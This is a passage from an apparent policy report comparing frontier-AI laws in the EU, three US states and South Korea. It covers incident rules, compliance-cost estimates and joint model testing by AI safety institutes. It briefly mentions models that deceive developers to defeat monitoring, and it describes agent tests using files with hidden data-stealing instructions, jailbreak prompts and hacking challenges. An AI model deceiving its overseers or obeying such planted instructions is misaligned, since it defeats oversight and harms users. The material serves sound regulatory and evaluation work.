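| Incident deadline | Act: "without undue delay"; Code: 2 to 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No fixed period in the Act |
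| Whistleblower protection | Through general EU law | Yes | None in the Act | Yes | None in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation | $1m, then $3m per later violation | 30m won |
| Start date | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | January 2026 |

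Lawyers disagree about when Illinois's transparency reports start. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028. The statute attaches that date only to the framework and the audit, but a large developer's report has to summarise assessments made under the framework, so either reading is possible. The uncertainty should matter very little to developers, because California already requires the same report.

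### One release, filing by filing

Suppose a large American developer releases a new model in March 2028, when all the duties enacted so far will apply. The model is above every threshold, and the developer has signed the EU Code and sells the model in the United States, the EU, Britain and South Korea.

In the list below, "reusable" means one piece of work serves several authorities, and "duplicated" means the company has to submit much the same information again. "Extra" means work needed for only one regime, which is d in the earlier cost formula.

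- Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross 10^25 operations: a notice to the European Commission. Extra.
- Before release: current disclosure statements with New York's office, renewed every two years, and with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, renewed every year. Both ask for owners, addresses and three contacts. Duplicated.
- By release: a safety framework on the company's website for the three states, with a full copy to the EU AI Office. Reusable, if the company writes it to cover the wider European list of risks.
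- By release: a public transparency report for the three states. Reusable. A system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model, counts in all three, though Illinois wants the summaries in machine-readable form.
- By release: a model report to the AI Office under the Code. Partly duplicated, since it draws on the same test results but asks for more detail.
- By release: the EU's technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data and information for companies that build on the model. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists these alongside the duty to appoint a European representative. Extra.
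- As the ministry requires: the results of risk management for South Korea, and a local agent if the company is big enough there. The evidence is reusable, the agent is extra.
- Every three months, or on another agreed schedule: summaries of risks from internal use, to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's office and the Illinois agency. Reusable.
- Once a year: the Illinois audit. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted report to the agency and the attorney general. Extra.

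Britain requires no filing, though its institute may ask for access. Nothing on the list is in conflict with anything else.

A single American authority could merge the two disclosure statements and the quarterly summaries, but it could do nothing about the European documents, which make up most of the extra work apart from the audit. The laws already allow the company to reuse most of the shared safety work, because the three states accept the same published documents and the AI Office asks for much of the same evidence.

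### One serious incident

Three months later, at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the developer learns that an intruder has copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The intruder has used the model to damage a German hospital's computer systems beyond repair, which has led to a patient being injured. The developer has reason to think that other hospitals are in immediate danger.

- By 9 a.m. on Tuesday: a warning to a suitable police or public safety agency, under the 24-hour rule in all three states. Reusable. Each statute leaves the choice of agency open, so one call could satisfy all three.
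- By Wednesday: a report to the AI Office, because the Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Extra.
- By 9 a.m. on Thursday: reports to New York's office and to both the Illinois agency and the Illinois attorney general. Duplicated, since all three want the same short statement.
- By Saturday: a report to the AI Office on the cybersecurity breach. Reusable, if Wednesday's report already covered it.
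- By Tuesday two weeks later: a report to California's Office of Emergency Services, and to the AI Office on the patient's injury. Duplicated for California, reusable for the EU.
- After that: updates to the AI Office at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Extra.

South Korea's Act sets no reporting deadline in hours or days, and Britain has no frontier AI law that would require a report. The US state laws apply even though the hospital is in Germany, because their definitions of an incident do not mention where the injury happened.

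The company could meet all six deadlines by writing one good report on Tuesday and sending it to everyone, so the deadlines are weaker evidence of fragmentation than they seem. The three states let a company amend its report when it learns more, and their rule against misleading statements exempts statements about risk that were reasonable and made in good faith. The forms may differ, since the Commission has published a template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, and a state could ask for another layout. But a company in a crisis would probably worry more about discovering the facts by Wednesday than about copying them into a second form.

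The authorities could also pass reports along themselves. New York's office may send them to other government bodies at its discretion. California and Illinois expressly allow their authorities to send reports to the federal government but do not mention foreign regulators, so EU regulators would still need their own copy.

The definitions of an incident cause more trouble than the deadlines. If the intruder had stolen the weights and done nothing with them, the EU Code would still require a report within five days, because it treats a serious breach as an incident in itself. The three states require a report of stolen weights only if somebody dies or is injured.

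All three state laws also require a report when a model deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU's list of serious incidents consists of harms and security breaches, so it probably doesn't cover a deceptive model caught in time. The developer might still have to reassess the model's risks, but that is slower than an incident report.

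A company can deal with this by reporting any incident that meets either definition to every authority. Authorities that want comparable figures have a harder problem, because California's annual count of incidents and the EU's would use different definitions.

### The CSIS comparison

The most detailed comparison of these regimes is *Toward a Federal Framework*, written by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It compares nine texts clause by clause, with analysis up to June 2026. Six are state bills: the laws of California, New York and Illinois, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024. The other three are the safety chapter of the EU Code, the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic's proposal for legislation.

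All nine texts include four measures: a safety framework, some form of publication, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risks. Nearly all also require companies to secure their models. Whistleblower protection and incident reporting are common but not universal.

This is good evidence that people drafting frontier rules have similar ideas, but weaker evidence that legal duties are similar, because only three of the nine texts are enacted laws and CSIS left out South Korea and China. The texts also agree less on publication than they appear to. California requires companies to publish the framework, with redactions, while the EU Code calls for a public summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. EU residents may therefore learn more from the framework a company publishes under California law than from any summary it publishes under the EU Code.

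CSIS found four main differences:

- Who has duties. SB 1047 would have reached the operators of computing clusters, while California's current law covers only developers.
- Which models count. The EU starts at 10^25 operations and can designate smaller models.
- Which risks count. Every American text covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crime with little human control, and most add loss of control. The EU adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.
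- How bad the harm must be. The states set high thresholds for deaths or damage, while the EU counts a single death, a violation of fundamental rights or serious environmental harm.

The difference in thresholds could be large in practice. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. That would put about 18 models under the EU's main duties and three under the states' laws. The American figure is probably too low by now, because the three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) all date from 2025 and the state laws also count the computation used in later fine-tuning.

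CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, risks and harms than any state law. This is generally right about scope, but the European rules do not include everything in the American ones. As the example of the deceptive model shows, a company that complied only with the EU Code could still fail to file a report that California requires.

Some of CSIS's details also need correcting against the statutes. CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but the deadline in the enrolled text is 72 hours, which leaves California as the only one of the three states with a different deadline. CSIS says California's law applies from January 2027, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives January 2026. CSIS also suggests that third-party evaluators could face penalties under the Illinois law, but that law's penalty clause for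 audits and reports names only large developers. These corrections don't affect the four shared measures, but they slightly change how the states compare.

CSIS does not attribute this convergence to the EU exporting its rules. The American threshold of 10^26 comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, and largely the same companies, academics and campaigners then took part on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and later chaired the EU Code's working group on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report that shaped California's law.

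As with correlated testers, agreement between the laws is weaker evidence that the rules are right when the same people advise several legislatures than when each legislature works alone. The laws also share omissions. An early version of New York's bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, but legislators removed the ban. California and New York both considered compulsory outside evaluation and dropped it after industry opposition. CSIS describes the surviving measures as the least that everyone could accept.

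### Whether the American laws are a patchwork

Law firms disagree about how much the three state laws differ. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law adds to an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says that together they create a national standard in practice. DLA Piper (2026) also sees a national standard emerging.

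By a simple count, the three states' laws look like a patchwork. They agree in only three of the table's eight rows: who is covered, the published framework and risk assessment. They differ on audits, incident deadlines, whistleblowers, penalties and start dates.

But the count treats differing rules as contradictory even when a company can comply with all of them. A company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit, and it can protect whistleblowers everywhere without breaking New York law. EU rules can also be compatible with state rules. CSIS reports that the EU requires companies to keep records for ten years, while California requires them to keep unredacted text for five, so a company can comply with both by keeping everything for ten. In all five rows where the states differ, one state's rule is at least as strict as the others', and that state is usually Illinois.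 A developer that met the Illinois standard would have done nearly all the substantive work required by the other two states. It would still have to file separately in each state and pay a share of the cost of running the New York and Illinois programmes.

As written, the three laws set nearly the same standard, though developers must file paperwork with several authorities. A developer doesn't have to run its safety programme differently in New York and California, so "patchwork" isn't a fair description.

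The laws could diverge. New York's office can consider new reporting requirements without going back to the legislature, and Illinois auditors may develop expectations that other states do not share. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. New York's office begins recommending changes in 2028 and the Illinois agency in 2029. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 and the others did not, the three laws would no longer cover the same companies. The California department must consider federal and international thresholds, but it does not have to match New York's.

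Penalties also add up across states, so a large developer that failed to report the same incident in all three could face up to $3 million for first violations, and up to $7 million if it had broken each law before. Those sums are small for companies of this size, and only the attorneys general can seek them. The New York and Illinois laws give private citizens no right to sue over violations. California's law lets employees who assess or manage critical safety risks sue a developer that silences them or retaliates against them for reporting dangers.

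Much of the complaint about state AI laws concerns legislation on subjects other than frontier AI. CSIS says states have introduced hundreds of AI bills in recent years. ZwillGen (2025) describes bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* contrasts the RAISE Act with the many bills on algorithmic discrimination, which regulate any organisation that uses AI tools. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

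Frontier developers cannot ignore those other laws. A company that trains a frontier model and also runs a public chatbot may face different rules on children's safety in every state where it has users. Its legal position as a whole may well be a patchwork. But displacing three similar laws on catastrophic risk might bring the company little relief if Congress left the chatbot laws in place. The number of bills is a poor guide here, because most bills never pass and most of those that do have nothing to do with testing frontier models.

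There are also few other foreign regimes to add, and for now a frontier developer is more likely to have no authority to report to than too many. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by an international group based in China, assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

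### Enforcement by the EU

The largest difference between the regimes is in what an authority can do to a company that does not cooperate. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, in force since 2 August 2026, let it proceed in stages:

1. It can demand documents and information, giving its reasons and a deadline.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through the company's interface or to the source code.
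3. It can require the company to comply with the Act or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it from the European market.
4. It can fine the company, including for wrong answers or refusing access.

A binding request for information from the Commission comes at the start of the process and is not a finding that the company has broken the law. Before issuing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. If fined, the company can go to the EU's Court of Justice. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

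The EU can impose much larger fines than the states can. A company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3% of it, or €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California. The power to withdraw a model may matter more. CSIS observed that no authority could have forced Anthropic to withhold Mythos from public release, as the company chose to do in April 2026. Since August, the Commission has been able to order a model off the European market, but it would first have to establish a serious risk.

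The Commission's right of access could also produce a real conflict, which the state laws do not. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to block people who were not American citizens from accessing the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable. If the US government issued such an order for a model already on sale in Europe, and the AI Office then demanded access to evaluate it, the developer could not obey both.

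## What complying with several regimes costs

Two governments' orders rarely conflict directly. The more common complaint is that complying with many regimes is expensive. Cost estimates range from about a million euros per model to hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they measure different things.

### The $600 billion estimate

The largest figure comes from CCIA, the trade group that Schruers heads. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by chief economist Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. This figure measures a gain to the Treasury, not what developers spend on compliance. CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

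About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper procurement. The federal government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or roughly $1.3 trillion over ten years. Wagener uses a figure from CCIA's own research that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive. He supposes that uniform rules would raise adoption among contractors by 20%, multiplies the two percentages to get 3%, and assumes that contractors would pass the whole gain on in lower prices. He gives no source for the 20%. The calculation is also correct only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If 40 in 100 already used it, a 20% rise would add only eight.

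The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), published by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Arnon expects AI to raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Wagener converts this to about $660 billion in that year, counts 17.3% of each year's gain as federal revenue, and adds up the ten years.

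Arnon's 1.5% is the difference between an economy with generative AI and one without it, and his model does not include state laws. Wagener labels the higher path as GDP "With Federal Preemption", which credits preemption with the whole economic benefit of AI. This assumes businesses would gain nothing from AI while state laws stayed in force, yet Arnon cites a survey in which 26.4% of workers were already using generative AI at work in late 2024, without any preemption.

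The two parts of the estimate are also inconsistent. For procurement, Wagener assumes that preemption increases adoption by 20%, but for tax revenue he in effect assumes that preemption accounts for all adoption. If preemption raised the economic gain from AI by the same 20%, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion, which still depends on an unsourced assumption. Arnon's "very preliminary" estimate is that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same decade, less than Wagener attributes to preemption alone.

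Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had put the saving at up to $269 billion. That version assumed a 25% productivity gain, which made the procurement saving larger than in the November version, at $65 billion. But it held AI's contribution to GDP at $120 billion a year, so the extra tax revenue came to only $204 billion. In the November version, that contribution grows every year. The total more than doubled because Wagener changed his assumptions about AI's benefits, and he had no new measurement of what state laws cost.

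Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The figure covers state AI laws of every kind, including the 131 that Wagener counted as enacted in 2025. Only California had enacted a frontier-safety law when he published the estimate. Different rules could plausibly slow adoption in general, as he argues, because vendors spend time on state-specific features and insurers charge more for legal risk. But he imagines a firm certifying one model for California and another for New York, which the frontier laws do not require. His estimate cannot show how much Congress would save by displacing only the frontier laws.

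The US Chamber of Commerce has a smaller estimate with a different weakness. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) started from a study that projected a 1% fall in Colorado's productivity from SB 205, the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. They used a commercial economic model to extend this to the whole country and estimated a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion of GDP by 2030. But this assumes every state has Colorado's rule, so it doesn't measure the cost of differences between states. A single federal law with the same wording would cost just as much, which makes the estimate an argument against the content of SB 205.

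### What officials have estimated

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Justice Department expected SB 53 to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, for eight staff and outside consultants. The committee did not estimate developers' costs.

Its estimate was also for a July draft that would have had the department handle incident reports and receive summaries of outside audits. Legislators later moved incident reporting to another office and dropped the audits, but the final analysis by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) repeated the old figures. The department has since asked for funding that includes about $250,000 a year for consultants, according to Industry Insider — California's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*.

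New York charges large developers for all the direct and indirect costs of its oversight office, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. If the office cost $2 million a year, as in the California estimate, and five companies split the cost equally, each would pay $400,000.

The annual audit in Illinois is probably the most expensive single duty in the three state laws, but there seems to be no official estimate of its cost. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that TechNet, another trade group, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection is fair. The lack of a standard also makes the audit hard to price, because a developer cannot know in advance how much evidence an auditor will want. Keith reports that Schruers suggested at the December panel drawing on bodies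 such as the International Organization for Standardization. A common standard would make the audit's cost more predictable, and if other states adopted audits, one audit might satisfy them all.

The European Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal for the AI Act in 2021. The assessment could not estimate the cost of the duties for general-purpose models because the proposal did not yet contain them.

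### An estimate for general-purpose models

The only direct estimate for such models seems to be The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules. It priced the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, which it considered the most demanding version then under negotiation, and counted three expenses:

- Internal evaluations: five extra full-time staff for three months, at San Francisco salaries. The time rises by a third for each tenfold increase in training computation.
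- External evaluations: about €100,000 to €410,000, based on interviews and on prices in industries such as medical devices.
- Documentation and quality management: a flat €360,000, based on the Commission's 2021 figures for high-risk systems.

The table gives the results, with the cost in euros added up from the three items.

| Training computation | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
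|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61m | €0.8m | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234m | €1.0m | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993m | €1.4m | 0.07% |

The authors call these back-of-the-envelope calculations, and the enacted law differs from the draft. The estimate also leaves out some potentially expensive work, such as securing the model's weights against theft and reporting incidents after release.

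The percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the purchase of all the chips and a year of staff costs. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros. If training cost €50 million, the same compliance work would come to about 2% of the training cost, instead of 0.42%.

Even so, money would be a serious obstacle for the largest developers only if the estimate were far too low. A company that repeated all the work for each of five regimes would pay about €7 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations, or 0.35% of the investment. If each regime actually cost ten times the estimate, the total would be €70 million, or 3.5% of the investment. That would be 0.35% of a year's revenue for the company with €20 billion in turnover used earlier to illustrate EU fines.

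Developers would spend some of this money even if no law required it. The sponsors of SB 53 argued, in a letter quoted by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses, that the bill's requirements are minimal compared with what large companies already do voluntarily. The sponsors had an interest in saying so, but the companies do already publish system cards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), on structured arguments that a model is safe, agrees with Belfield that the few developers affected can absorb the cost, but gives no figure.

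States can make it easier to comply with their differing laws without preemption. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the amendment may make it somewhat easier to comply in several states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amended law also allows a form of deemed compliance, in which New York's office can designate a federal incident-reporting standard as an alternative to its own. California has a similar provision.

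### Whether smaller firms pay more

Keith reports that Schruers also warned that costs would be particularly heavy for smaller businesses. He has a point about fixed costs, since a bill of €1.4 million is about 0.3% of revenue for a company that earns €500 million and 14% for one that earns €10 million. The Future Society's figures show a similar pattern among developers. Compliance costs as a share of investment are about 19 times higher for a model trained with 10^24 operations than for one trained with 10^26.

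But according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the thresholds exempt nearly all small firms, including any company in New York that only uses, hosts or builds on other developers' models. A start-up above the computation threshold but below the revenue one could publish a shorter transparency report that gives basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but no risk assessments. Few companies that can afford such a training run would find this report hard to write.

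The argument is stronger near the thresholds. New York's revenue test includes affiliates, so a small laboratory owned by a large group could face the full duties. A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on the safety framework, the quarterly summaries, the Illinois audit and a share of the states' administrative costs all at once. If the states divided those costs equally, the smallest of the large developers would pay the highest percentage of its revenue. The EU's 10^25 threshold has no revenue test, so a start-up could face the EU's main duties long before those of the American states.

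Most of the evidence about small businesses concerns laws other than the frontier-safety laws. Crenshaw and Richards report that 65% of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. A third said they would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's. These figures come from a trade group's survey and measure worry and intentions. The rules the Chamber discusses cover businesses that use AI, for instance to make decisions about customers. Crenshaw and Richards give the example of a coffee shop owner who might hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. The frontier-safety laws put no duties on that owner, so displacing them would bring very little relief. Laws on AI use may well impose real costs on small firms, which is a reason to look at those laws.

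Compliance could still affect small firms indirectly if developers raised their prices or released models later. A few million euros spread over a large developer's customers would hardly affect prices, but delayed releases could matter more.

### Delay, scarce staff and secrecy

None of the three American state laws makes a developer wait for approval before releasing a model, so a developer that prepares its documents during training need not lose time. Outside testing is more likely to cause delay, and the length of the delay depends on whether testers work one after another or at the same time. If each of five testers needed three weeks, testing would take 15 weeks in sequence but three weeks in parallel.

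Even a short delay could cost more than the paperwork. Suppose a new model would add 5% to the revenue of a company that earns €20 billion a year. Each week of delay would then cost about €19 million in sales, while doing all the work on The Future Society's list five times would cost €7 million. The estimate is too high if customers buy a week later, and too low if they sign long contracts with a rival. Wagener lists delayed releases among the costs of different state laws but does not say how long the delays are. Without data on release dates and testing periods, nobody can tell whether delay is the largest cost of having several authorities or a negligible one.

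Skilled staff are a separate constraint, because spending more does not quickly increase their number. The Future Society assumed that each internal evaluation team of five would include two specialists in attacking models to find their weaknesses, at salaries of about €425,000. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, each specialist would work for a little over five months. Repeating that for five regimes would take nearly four and a half years of specialists' time per model, which they could not spend on other safety work. Most of this burden would disappear if authorities accepted the same evaluations.

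Government safety institutes need some of the same evaluators as AI companies. Enforcing a disclosure law requires fewer of them. The eight posts that California's Justice Department planned were for lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. A state that wanted its own testing laboratory would have to compete with the institutes and the companies for evaluators.

None of these estimates includes the risk of leaks, which is the hardest part to quantify. Each extra body that holds a dangerous finding makes a leak more likely, as the earlier arithmetic showed. How much this matters depends on what the body receives. In New York, developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe and justify the redactions where possible. The state must also provide a secure way to submit the confidential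 summaries. A redacted public framework reveals little, but a tester with access to an unreleased model or an EU official with access to source code could learn far more.

If regulators accepted common documents, developers would have less work, but this exposure would not necessarily fall. For example, if New York designated a federal standard for incident reports, a developer that chose to follow it would write only the federal report. It would still have to send New York a copy, so just as many authorities would hold the information.

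## What a second government tester finds

A second test of an unreleased model can be worth the extra staff time and the risk of leaks if it finds something the first one missed. There is little public evidence on whether second tests do this. Where several institutes have tested the same model and published the details, comparing their results has mostly revealed problems in the tests rather than new dangers in the model. Finding those problems is still useful because a regulator that relies on one institute's report also relies on any mistakes in it.

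### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B in the first joint exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They used three public benchmarks, standard sets of questions with known answers. According to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the aim was to try out the process, and members knew that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

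On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the American team reported a score of 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples. The teams then shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They found they had set different limits on answer length and used different methods to extract the final answer. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. About 60% of the errors Singapore had first counted therefore came from how the test was run.

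Without the other two results, the Singaporean team would have had little reason to look for a fault. Another government was not strictly necessary, since a second team in Singapore with its own code might have noticed the same thing.

The teams' scores differed more on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer. The model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British team's. No team had made a mistake this time, but the American team had refined its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the others had given basic instructions. Which score is more informative depends on the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to find out whether a determined criminal could get dangerous help from a model, a tester who puts in little effort will make the model look safer than it is.

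Only the American team ran the third benchmark, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the team wrote its worked examples in English for every language, which may have lowered the model's scores.

### What human graders caught

Two larger exercises followed, in which more institutes took an active part.

| | Autumn 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
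|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two on fraud and data leaks, two on cyber tasks, names withheld |
| Tasks | Maths, reading, multilingual questions | Handling harmful requests; cyber challenges | Avoiding fraud and data leaks while using software tools; cyber challenges |
| Languages | 14 in one test | 10 | 9 |
| Institutes that ran a model | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia | Singapore, UK, France, South Korea, Australia, EU AI Office |

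In February 2025, Singapore tested both models in all ten languages with prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its safeguards). Another language model graded the answers, and native speakers from the participating institutes then graded them again. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the human and automated grades differed for more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, they differed because the automated grader had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

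This is the clearest example in the three exercises of extra institutes finding something the lead institute's automated test missed. Singapore could have hired Japanese and Farsi speakers, but the other institutes already had them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from a developers' industry group, cites the exercise in discussing safety training that weakens outside English.

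Other institutes also supplied test material. France contributed its own cyber benchmark of 13,000 prompts, which the British institute ran ten times on Mistral Large.

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each language, such as a request to commit fraud, or a harmless request to read a file that contains a hidden instruction to steal data. Human graders judged that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the other in 23%. The two automated graders disagreed with the humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. The automated graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

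Errors of that size could change a regulator's decision. If humans would pass a model on 46% of tasks and a lenient grader wrongly passed it on another 23%, the reported score would be 69%. Human grades are also imperfect. The graders in this exercise sometimes disagreed, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

A network of ten members may produce fewer than ten independent tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded each institute's role in each exercise and found evidence that the institute had run a model in 13 of 29 cases. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Canada, a much richer country than Kenya, has no documented model runs in any exercise. The published reports may leave out some work, so 13 is a minimum.

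The United States took no part in the third exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no later one published by October 2026. But the British, Australian and EU teams in the third exercise all used the American institute's version of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, so an undetected bug in that code could have affected all three. Sharing the code was sensible, but it created the risk of shared blind spots described in the earlier calculation.

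### Why the same test gives different scores

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. The third exercise gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 simpler hacking tasks. One model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 39. If two institutes each made a single attempt, they could disagree on about half the tasks without either having made a mistake. Averaging over several attempts gives steadier results, and in this exercise the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

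The scoring rule can affect a result as much as chance does. If a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. When the American institute tested OpenAI's o1 on Cybench, the model solved 35% of the challenges on an average attempt and, in the same runs, 45% at least once in ten attempts, according to the two institutes' technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The higher figure is more relevant to hacking, because an attacker can keep trying and can see when an attack has worked.

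Settings had less effect in the third exercise than the pilot suggested they would. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference to success on the cyber tasks, and doubling the amount of text a model could process added almost nothing. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, worsened one model's performance but not the other's. Seah and colleagues name Model E as the one that got worse, whereas UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, names Model F. The labels seem to have been swapped, so an official who read only the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

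The test software can fail as well. According to the same summary, the models ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the cyber tasks they failed. The scores may therefore be too low, although a more capable model might have worked around the faults.

Some disagreements come from differences in national law, so no technical standard can remove them. One prompt in the February exercise was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian graders pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was not harmful there.

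### What another country could accept

Mutual recognition can mean accepting another institute's evidence or accepting its verdict. The February exercise came close to sharing only evidence. Singapore ran the models, sent out the answers, and let each institute judge them in its own language. If a European regulator judged the answers from an American test this way, the developer would need to give access only once, and the regulator would still decide what counted as a failure.

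To do this safely, the regulator would need the exact version of the model, the prompts, the limits on length, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the full transcripts, as well as the score. Transcripts would let it find errors like Singapore's in the maths test. They would help less if the first tester had not tried hard enough, because they would show the model's weak performance but not how well it could have done with better instructions.

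Agreeing on methods in advance makes results easier to compare. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that shared prompts and a common tool, the UK institute's Inspect, saved time in the February 2025 cyber tests. Institutes could standardise how they record and report tests but still design different tests to avoid shared blind spots.

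The science may also be too unsettled for a common pass mark. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, said in December 2024 that policymakers could not easily recommend safeguards when "we don't actually know which ones work", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Is Hard to Steer With Science in Flux*. She also said the network's members were working towards interoperable tests. The exercises have made progress towards that goal, but they were studies of testing methods, mostly on open models, so they cannot show how often a second institute would find a serious weakness in an unreleased frontier model.

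### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The American and British AI safety institutes tested two frontier models together in late 2024: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, and OpenAI's o1, released in December. Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. Both gave their findings to each model's developer before its release. For o1, the American institute also brought in specialists from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security.

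The table combines results from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* with o1 results from the technical report and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The best comparison model's score on the same test is in brackets.

| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, cyber | 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | 36% of challenges at "apprentice" level (29%) |
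| Sonnet, software | 57% on improving AI models (48%) | 66% on software engineering (64%) |
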